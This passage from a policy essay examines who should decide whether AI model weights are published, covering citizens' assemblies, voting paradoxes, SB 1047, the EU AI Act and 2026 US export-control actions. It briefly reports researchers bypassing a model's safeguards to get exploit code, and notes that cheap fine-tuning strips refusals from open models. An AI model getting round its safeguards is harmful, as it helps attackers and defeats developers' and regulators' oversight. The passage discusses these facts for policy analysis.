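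The comments are also dated. According to Hyperdimensional, many respondents wanted developers to keep frontier models closed at first and open them, or similar models, after a delay. The newsletter estimated that open models were then 12 to 18 months behind closed ones, so the market already provided the delay. AISI later estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity. The two estimates use different measures, but some respondents who were content with the delay in 2024 might not be now.

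### Deliberation by people chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is meant to combine a poll's breadth with the knowledge that a consultation collects. Organisers usually write to a large number of random households, then draw members by lottery from the people who accept, using stratified sampling so that the group matches the population in traits such as age, sex, region and education. The members read briefings, question experts and interested groups, discuss the issue in small groups, and vote on recommendations. Companies and campaigners can give evidence, but only the members vote. Seger and colleagues think this gives the result a stronger claim to legitimacy than public comments or a committee of interested organisations.

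Some self-selection remains. If 20,000 households receive a letter and 600 people accept, the lottery can correct for age or region, but not easily for the willingness of all 600 to give up several weekends to talk about AI. Offering payment and childcare reduces this self-selection.

An assembly's size matters as well. Suppose that 45% of the population would favour publishing a certain kind of model if everyone had heard the same evidence as the assembly. A simple random sample of 100 people would still have about a 13% chance of containing a majority in favour. With 1,000 people, the chance falls below 0.1%. A narrow vote in a small assembly is therefore weak evidence of what the public would want, though a vote of 80 out of 100 would be strong evidence.

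Organisers can influence the result through the briefings and experts they choose. If a company pays for the assembly, chooses its question and writes the briefing, choosing members by lottery is not enough to make the process fair. A committee with members from both sides of the dispute could approve the material, and the organisers could publish all of it.

Unlike a national legislature, an assembly can include people from several countries, which suits a decision to publish weights that anyone in the world can download. Seger and colleagues note that such methods have gained some use even under authoritarian governments, which find the name "deliberative governance" less threatening. An assembly could in principle hear from someone like Gladstein's dissident, although she might not be safe speaking in it.

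Companies have run a few exercises of this kind. Seger and colleagues report that Meta quietly held national and international pilots and then a nearly worldwide process, and that Twitter planned pilots before its sale. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how generative AI chatbots should behave, including how they should give advice. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time, but it did not ask the participants whether it should.

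The same year, the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit co-founded by Seger's co-author Divya Siddarth, worked with Anthropic to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained an experimental model to follow those rules. Nobody briefed the participants, so the exercise was closer to an online vote than to an assembly. It had a small effect on a real product, because Anthropic added a principle about disability rights from the exercise to the rules for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

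At least one exercise has changed how a model behaves, but none is known to have changed whether a developer published a model's weights. This may be because release decisions affect a company's profits and competitors more than another rule for its chatbot does. Seger and colleagues suggest that companies will sometimes want to hand over a difficult decision because they face pressure from several sides. That incentive is weaker when the public might choose an option that would put the company out of business.

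Assemblies are also slow. Recruiting, informing and hearing one takes months, while Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after it began hosting the model. It would make more sense to ask an assembly for a lasting rule on matters such as which dangerous abilities should delay publication and for how long. Experts could then test each new model against the rule.

### How the options shape the answer

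Even with a perfect sample and a well-informed public, the result depends on which options people can choose and how the organisers count the votes. Suppose there are three options for a new frontier model: open release of its weights, hosted access, and closure, where nobody outside the company may use it. The figures in this example are invented.

| Share of the public | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
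|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Closure | Hosted access | Open release |
| 35% | Open release | Hosted access | Closure |
| 25% | Hosted access | Divided | Divided |

If everyone names one favourite, closure wins with 40% and hosted access comes last, so a newspaper could truthfully report that closure was the public's first choice. But 60% prefer hosted access to closure, because the supporters of open release would rather have a hosted model than none. And 65% prefer hosted access to open release, because the supporters of closure would rather the developer kept control. Hosted access would therefore beat each of the other options in a two-way vote. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet winner.

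Suppose a pollster leaves out hosted access and asks people to choose between open release and closure. The 25% who wanted hosted access then decide the result. Open release starts with 35% and closure with 40%, so open release wins if it gets more than 15 of those 25 points, ties if it gets exactly 15, and loses if it gets fewer. The winning side could then claim a majority for a policy that most people like less than hosted access. A ranked ballot that eliminates the option with the fewest first choices would have the same effect, because it would drop hosted access in the first round.

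A real survey shows a similar pattern. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute offered likely voters three approaches to advanced AI, two at a time:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory guardrails or a temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful systems or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

Only 21% of voters chose a ban when guardrails were also an option, but an opponent of AI could publish only the last line and say that 63% wanted one. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports the same effect for data centres. Support for a local ban was 57% when the alternative was data centres with no special rules for AI, but 38% when the alternative included guardrails. That 19-point drop is much larger than the survey's margin of error of 4.2 points.

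The guardrails option had an advantage, though, because respondents were told that it would stop people from using AI to create biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, but not whether any rule could achieve this or what the drawbacks would be. Achieving it is especially hard with open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. If respondents had read that effective guardrails might require developers to keep some weights private, some of the 66% might have changed their minds.

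There may also be no Condorcet winner. If a third of the public ranks open release first, hosted access second and closure third; another third ranks hosted access first, closure second and open release third; and the last third ranks closure first, open release second and hosted access third, each option loses to one of the others by two to one. If the options are voted on in pairs, whoever sets the order of the votes can then decide the outcome.

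A pollster who wants to learn what people think about releasing model weights should therefore ask them to rank several realistic options and publish the results for each pair of options. The options should include delayed release, which many of NTIA's respondents wanted, and access for approved researchers. An assembly has the further advantage that its members can reject the options they are given and propose their own.

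## Restrictions made by legislatures

Elected legislatures can make rules that developers have to follow, whereas citizens' assemblies can only advise. California, New York and the European Union have passed legislation on the most capable AI models since 2024, although California's governor vetoed the state's first bill. None of this legislation bans open weights outright, but it gives developers duties that are easier to meet if they keep a model on their own computers. Its effect on open weights therefore depends on which models it covers and what it requires of a developer that no longer controls every copy.

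### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at the market price of computing. It would also have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the cost thresholds.

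These thresholds were high. Training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the minimum of 10^26. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight in use and each token of training data. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would have reached the threshold only after about 160 trillion tokens (10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 billion)), roughly ten times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. Later rounds of training add to the total, but the bill might well not have covered the strongest open-weight model of 2026.

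Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol and publish it with any sensitive details removed. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision.

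The provision that mattered most for open weights barred developers from making a model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a derivative of it, would cause or materially enable critical harm. Suppose a model could guide an attack on a power grid, but a classifier on the developer's servers reliably blocked such requests. The developer might lawfully have offered hosted access but not published the weights, because users could run their own copies without the classifier. To publish the weights, the developer would have needed good evidence that the model lacked the dangerous ability or that its safeguards would survive tampering.

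The bill included a limited test of marginal risk. It did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than a covered model. Because other covered models did not qualify as such sources, a developer could not have excused its release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous covered model.

The bill treated cheap fine-tuning less carefully. Its definition of derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software but, read literally, included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less. The legislators can hardly have intended this gap, since the same bill required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. A court might have had to resolve the contradiction.

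### Copies outside the developer's control

The shutdown duty caused the sharpest dispute over open weights. Critics feared that it would require developers to be able to shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. Developers cannot do this once the weights have been downloaded, so such a requirement would have effectively banned publishing the weights of any covered model.

The final text avoided this by defining a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or derivative "controlled by a developer". The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) likewise described a duty to turn off models that companies directly control. This answered the critics, but the duty would not protect against a published model that turned out to be dangerous, so that protection had to come from the ban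 on unsafe release.

Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had some power over other people's copies of a model. They would have needed the ability to cut off any customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model, including any machines on which the customer ran models. The requirement would have applied to clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, a speed at which 10^26 operations take about 12 days. It would not have reached copies on private servers, whether a criminal or a hospital ran them.

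Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The theft or accidental release of a model's weights would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, so a leak like LLaMA's might have triggered a report if the model had been large and dangerous enough. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. A company expecting billions in revenue might have accepted that risk, but a court could also have ordered it to stop.

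Alongside its restrictions, the bill provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to help academic researchers and startups, although the cluster depended on later funding. The bill would also have given one of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models to a member of the open-source community.

### The governor's veto

In May 2024 California's senate passed a version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to California Compute. Legislators then changed the bill considerably. An analysis for a California Assembly committee lists proposed amendments to remove an exemption from some duties and add outside audits. The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August, and the Senate passed it the next day. Because of the changes, the May vote is stronger evidence of support for the general idea than for the final wording.

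Both sides lobbied hard over California's SB 1047. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports strong resistance from many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as a global hub. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI sold access to closed models, so the dispute did not simply divide companies that publish model weights from those that keep them private.

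On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected to deciding which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the public might gain a "false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that were based on more evidence and could keep up with the technology.

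The objection about size still seems fairly strong, as the calculation for Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests. But it is a better argument for also regulating dangerous smaller models than for leaving the large ones unregulated. The objection about settings is weak for models with open weights. A developer that publishes a model cannot know whether a copy will run in a classroom or a power station, so a rule that applies only to high-risk uses would cover whoever runs the copy rather than the developer, if the authorities could find that person.

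*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint press release from the bill's supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the decision a setback for responsible AI around the world. Newsom had overruled elected legislators, but Californians had elected him too, the state constitution gave him the veto, and he published his reasons. The legislature could have overridden him with a two-thirds vote in each house. The 32 senators who voted yes in May made up 80% of their chamber, but the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years, so in practice his decision was almost final.

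The veto was therefore a legitimate use of power, but it was not a public decision in favour of open weights, which Newsom did not mention in his veto message. In practice, the veto left each company to decide whether to release the models it had trained. Most of the people whom a release might harm or help lived outside California and could not vote for its governor or legislature.

### The European Union's exemption for open-source models

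The EU's AI Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough test: a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a thousandth of SB 1047's, but the basic duties are much lighter. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out these duties and the exemption for models under a free and open-source licence.

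| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy to comply with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
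| Notifying the Commission and managing systemic risks | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The European Commission (2025) repeats the two arguments for the exemption in its guidelines: open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the model's structure and instructions for its use has already been fairly transparent. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the copyright and summary duties still apply.

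A downloadable model qualifies for the exemption only if everyone is free to use, change and redistribute it without paying. The Commission rules out licences that allow only research or that require companies with more than a certain number of users to get a separate agreement. Meta's Llama licences set that threshold at 700 million monthly users. A developer can sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if commercial users have to pay for the model.

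For safety reasons, the guidelines allow a developer to check who is downloading a model, provided it does not discriminate unfairly, and allow the licence to forbid some especially dangerous uses. But approved users must still be free to pass the model on, so the check cannot keep the weights within an approved group. A developer that wants to give a model only to vetted laboratories cannot use the exemption.

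### When a model poses systemic risk

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means that their capabilities are high enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51 (as copied on ai-act-law.eu), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Llama 3.1 405B was above this threshold but below California's. Kimi K3.1 Pro would cross it after about 16 trillion training tokens.

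Ending the exemption at this point makes sense, because the argument for it was about transparency. Outsiders can learn something about a model from its published weights, but publishing them does nothing to stop an attacker from using the model. The developer must therefore notify the Commission, assess the risks and take steps to keep the model safe and secure, as the developer of a closed model must. Some of these steps, such as guarding the weights against theft, serve no purpose once anyone can download them. The developer therefore has to test the model and fix what the tests find before deciding whether to publish it.

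The Act sets no level of ability above which a developer may never publish weights, but the Commission can intervene in particular cases. *Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model, and Commission staff may first discuss the problem with the developer. A developer that ignores such a request can be fined, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

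The Commission could have the developer of a hosted model stop service across the EU within hours. If the developer had published the weights, a recall might get them taken down from the developer's own page and perhaps lead large European hosts to stop using them, but it would not remove the copies people already had. For open weights, the strongest power in the Act is therefore most useful before publication, when the Commission has the least experience of how people use the model.

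People who modify a model usually do not take on a developer's duties. The Commission's guidelines treat someone as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove the model's refusals. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee the risks of such large changes, which implies that it should foresee the risks of smaller ones. This approach spares small firms a heavy burden when they adapt a model to their trade, but someone who makes a dangerous model more dangerous may also have no duties as a provider, although other laws still apply to what that person does with it.

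A foreign developer can also decline to serve Europe. If it clearly excludes the EU market and a European company builds its model into a product anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties. Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU, though Meta's complaints at the time were largely about data protection. Europeans could still find the file, but a careful business would not have built on it. In such cases the law mainly reduces access for people who obey it.

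### The Act in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them and impose fines from 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the whole Act should be in effect by August 2028. The delays that received the most attention apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in regulated products, and not to the duties of model developers.

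Those delays came from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act from 27 July. A guide for companies, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, none of them to the exemption for open-source models. But one new rule affects some open releases. Since 2 December 2026, developers may not market AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable safeguards. The regulation's preamble says the safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". It also says corrective measures should take account of how the developer released the system, including open-source release. Whether a cheap fine-tune counts as a significant modification is likely to matter a good deal to developers of open image generators.

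The computing threshold is the most contested part of the rules for models. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Bengio and other experts also favoured revising it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still made no commitment, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

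The threshold determines how many open-weight developers keep the exemption. If the Commission raised it tenfold, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, and so might Kimi K3.1 Pro. Exempting K3.1 Pro would be hard to defend, given its results in AISI's hacking tests. A threshold based on such tests would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but developers would not know whether a model exceeded it until after training.

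Enforcement has begun slowly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The Commission's AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Both companies mainly sell closed models, so these inquiries are little evidence of how the Commission would treat a dangerous open model.

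### Later American laws and bills

California tried again in 2025 with a milder law, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It took effect in January 2026 and uses the same 10^26 threshold. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These duties apply whether a developer hosts its model or publishes the weights. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's shutdown duty and its ban on unsafe release, which was the provision that mattered most for open weights. A developer that describes its risks honestly can therefore still publish a dangerous model.

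New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, with an effective date of 1 January 2027, after legislators agreed to amend it to closely resemble California's law. When its sponsor, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, a political fund with money from AI investors and executives announced that it would campaign against him.

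In 2025 Congress considered proposals both to loosen and to tighten AI regulation. A ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws would have removed most state duties on open and closed developers alike, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned trade in AI technology with China. It might have made it a crime for an American company to publish model weights, since anyone in China could download them. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also proposed that developers of the largest models take part in a federal testing programme before release. Neither bill became law that year, and the main federal restrictions of 2026 came from the executive branch.

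### The legitimacy of the legislation

These laws do well on the questions of who decided and on what authority. Voters elect the European Parliament directly, and ministers from the national governments sit in the Council, which also had to agree. The EU treaties give both bodies power over the internal market. The weak point is the threshold for systemic risk, because the Commission can change it by a "delegated act", which Parliament and the Council can object to but don't have to approve. An executive body that the public did not elect can thus decide which open-source developers keep an exemption that the legislature wrote. That seems acceptable for a technical number that needs frequent updates, provided the Commission justifies its choice by the risk, and not only by the burden on European firms.

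The EU has also published its reasons in unusual detail, in the long preambles to its laws and in the guidelines, and it heard from many interests. Uuk reports that the Act's Advisory Forum has one co-chair representing commercial views and another representing non-commercial ones. It is more doubtful that ordinary citizens had much influence, since few people follow a dispute about compute thresholds. Users outside the EU had even less say, though their access may change if a developer delays or cancels a worldwide release to comply with EU rules.

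Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts, and legislators can correct the Act, as the 2026 amendments showed. California's legislature made a similar correction on its second attempt, when it answered a veto with a narrower bill that the same governor accepted. Such corrections take about a year or longer. A legislature that restricts open weights too tightly can loosen the rules for later models, but if it acts too late, people will already have downloaded the models it was worried about.

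## Restrictions made by executive order and export control

Legislatures often need a year or more to pass or correct a law on AI models, but a government department can act in an evening. In 2026 American officials made Anthropic withdraw two closed models and threatened a Chinese developer of open-weight models with sanctions, while Chinese ministries drafted export controls on AI. None of these steps needed a new law, so their legitimacy depends largely on how officials used their existing powers.

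### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic kept the weights private.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not US permanent residents. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would comply by switching off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality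 in real time.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. They had only had it for three days and could go back to older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Some businesses had a harder time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned clients to check their sales tools and programming software, because some adopt the newest model automatically.

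The order also affected the people who build the models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites estimates that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad, and concludes that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. This is an overstatement, because foreign-born engineers who are citizens or permanent residents could still use the models. But a ban could easily exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worried the government.

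The June order shows that a government can make a provider withdraw a hosted model from users worldwide within hours. Because the host controls access to the model, it can cut off an attacker, but officials can also cut off every user by ordering the host to do it.

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls can apply inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner there counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can issue such controls as general rules after inviting public comment. Commerce Secretary Lutnick instead used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

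Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal powers Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The export regulations allow the Commerce Department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Congress passed the 2018 Act, so the order had some basis in legislation, but Lutnick read both powers very broadly.

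The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence. The department had also never treated an AI model as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule of January 2025 covered model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it.

The boldest step was to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if the provider did not hand over its technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that House members thought existing law did not cover it.

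Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's reading a considerable stretch, since users receive only answers and never see the weights. The department's best reply is probably that access starts to look like a transfer of the technology if a foreign company can distill the model, asking it enough questions to train a copy on the answers. But the regulations exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program in the form that computers run is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is less convincing if distillation works much better than such reconstruction.

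Rozenshtein considers the order's legal basis plausible. He suggests that the department could have treated some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. This would match the danger more closely and would not justify blocking a foreigner's request for a translation, unless the company's filters were too weak to distinguish it from a request for controlled answers. Export law fits the weights themselves far better, so the department would have had a stronger case for stopping a company from sending unpublished weights abroad. However, Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls on weights that are already public work only at certain chokepoints.

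### The evidence and the settlement

The government acted after learning of a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He described the result of the bypass as a working cyber weapon. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence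 of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known.

Anthropic later tested its claim, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, this bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders who have Amazon's report could repeat the test. The company also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing centre, examined the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

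That is awkward for the department because in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). Without a published evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI judged the safeguards differently in June or the department gave more weight to one successful bypass than to their general strength.

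On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing his department's view of the "diversion risks now presented" (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 went back online on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

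Anthropic had made promises too, and DW reports that Lutnick's letter linked the decision to them. The company agreed to give the government earlier access to important new models, warn it quickly about serious bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this has little to do with the flaw Amazon found. Anthropic says some of it continued existing work, but the company was in a poor position to refuse while its newest products were switched off.

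### Early access for the government

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days before Lutnick's letter. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
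2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose the partners who get the model early.

The order also bars reading this process as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that Trump cited no statute allowing him to create a licensing system. It adds that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public gets it.

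The process had not yet been designed when it affected a release. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it not to open the model to everyone yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch twelve days later.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, argues that these steps together amount to licensing without a statute, because the executive now sets the standard a model must meet, helps choose who gets it first, and decides when the public may have it. No single step amounts to a licence, but the treatment of Anthropic made every later request hard to refuse. Although the Center leans left, the argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*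 (2026) had already described the order as involuntary preapproval in all but name.

The best evidence for this view is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked how the government could make the next company come forward if the process was voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary process backed by that threat works much like a licence for any company that has to plan a launch.

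The comparison with licensing is imperfect, because no developer has a legal duty to apply and the threat depends on a reading of export law that a court might reject. Anthropic had also worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and Lutnick still stopped the model, so its case does not show the government punishing a company for staying outside the process. The system is worse than licensing in one respect, because a company that cooperates still does not know whether it may sell its product, while a company with a licence does.

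Officials finished the framework by early August but did not publish it, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a developer could also share a covered model with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to get the text, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing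 Framework*.

The public cannot read the review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large developers saw it in advance, while open-source developers were largely left out. This is backwards if the aim is safety, because review before release matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* therefore argues that the review should take account of how a developer plans to release a model, and that the government should explain what happens when the review period runs out.

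The framework does poorly on the five questions about legitimacy. The president who ordered it was elected, but he let the head of an intelligence agency decide which models it covers, using classified tests. The order tells officials to design the process with AI developers and mentions no one else. As is standard in executive orders, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, which leaves a rejected developer with little to appeal to. CAISI could have been an independent check, but in November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

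### Washington and Kimi K3

With Kimi K3, Washington faced a model that no American company could switch off. Moonshot unveiled it in mid-July and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. A few days before that date, two senior officials made coordinated threats on X. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models secretly and on a large scale. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible.

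The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies may not send certain goods and technology without a licence. Adding Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, but would not by itself stop an American from downloading its models. S&P Global reported in July that the Commerce Department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to deal with the company, but the main sanctions law protects the exchange of "informational materials", and people would certainly argue in court that published weights qualify.

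The distillation charge convinced few of the specialists whom Uren cites. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how well K3 performed. His doubt is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if the government punished a Chinese rival for copying. Lambert also thought people overestimated the effect of distillation, which he believes is becoming less important in training. Neither showed that Moonshot had not distilled American models, only that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason for its success.

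Even if the charge of theft is true, it is a poor argument against open weights, because the theft would be just as wrong if Moonshot had kept the distilled model private and sold access to it. A government should respond to theft by penalising the company responsible. If it is worried about cyberattacks, it should assess what the model can do, regardless of who trained it or how. By relying on the charge of theft, officials avoided having to show that K3 was dangerous. In AISI and CAISI's tests, K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking.

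A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies asked for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. This is one anonymous account of private conversations. In public, OpenAI and Google signed the industry letter defending open weights, and Anthropic opposed a blanket ban. A company can oppose a ban in public and still ask for narrower rules that would hurt its competitors, but there is no public evidence that a large American developer formally proposed a ban that summer.

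Uren expected the administration to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List and predicted that the steady supply of highly capable open-weight models was ending. But the supply continued, and any pressure Washington applied in the meantime did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of K3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that started the dispute.

### China's draft export controls

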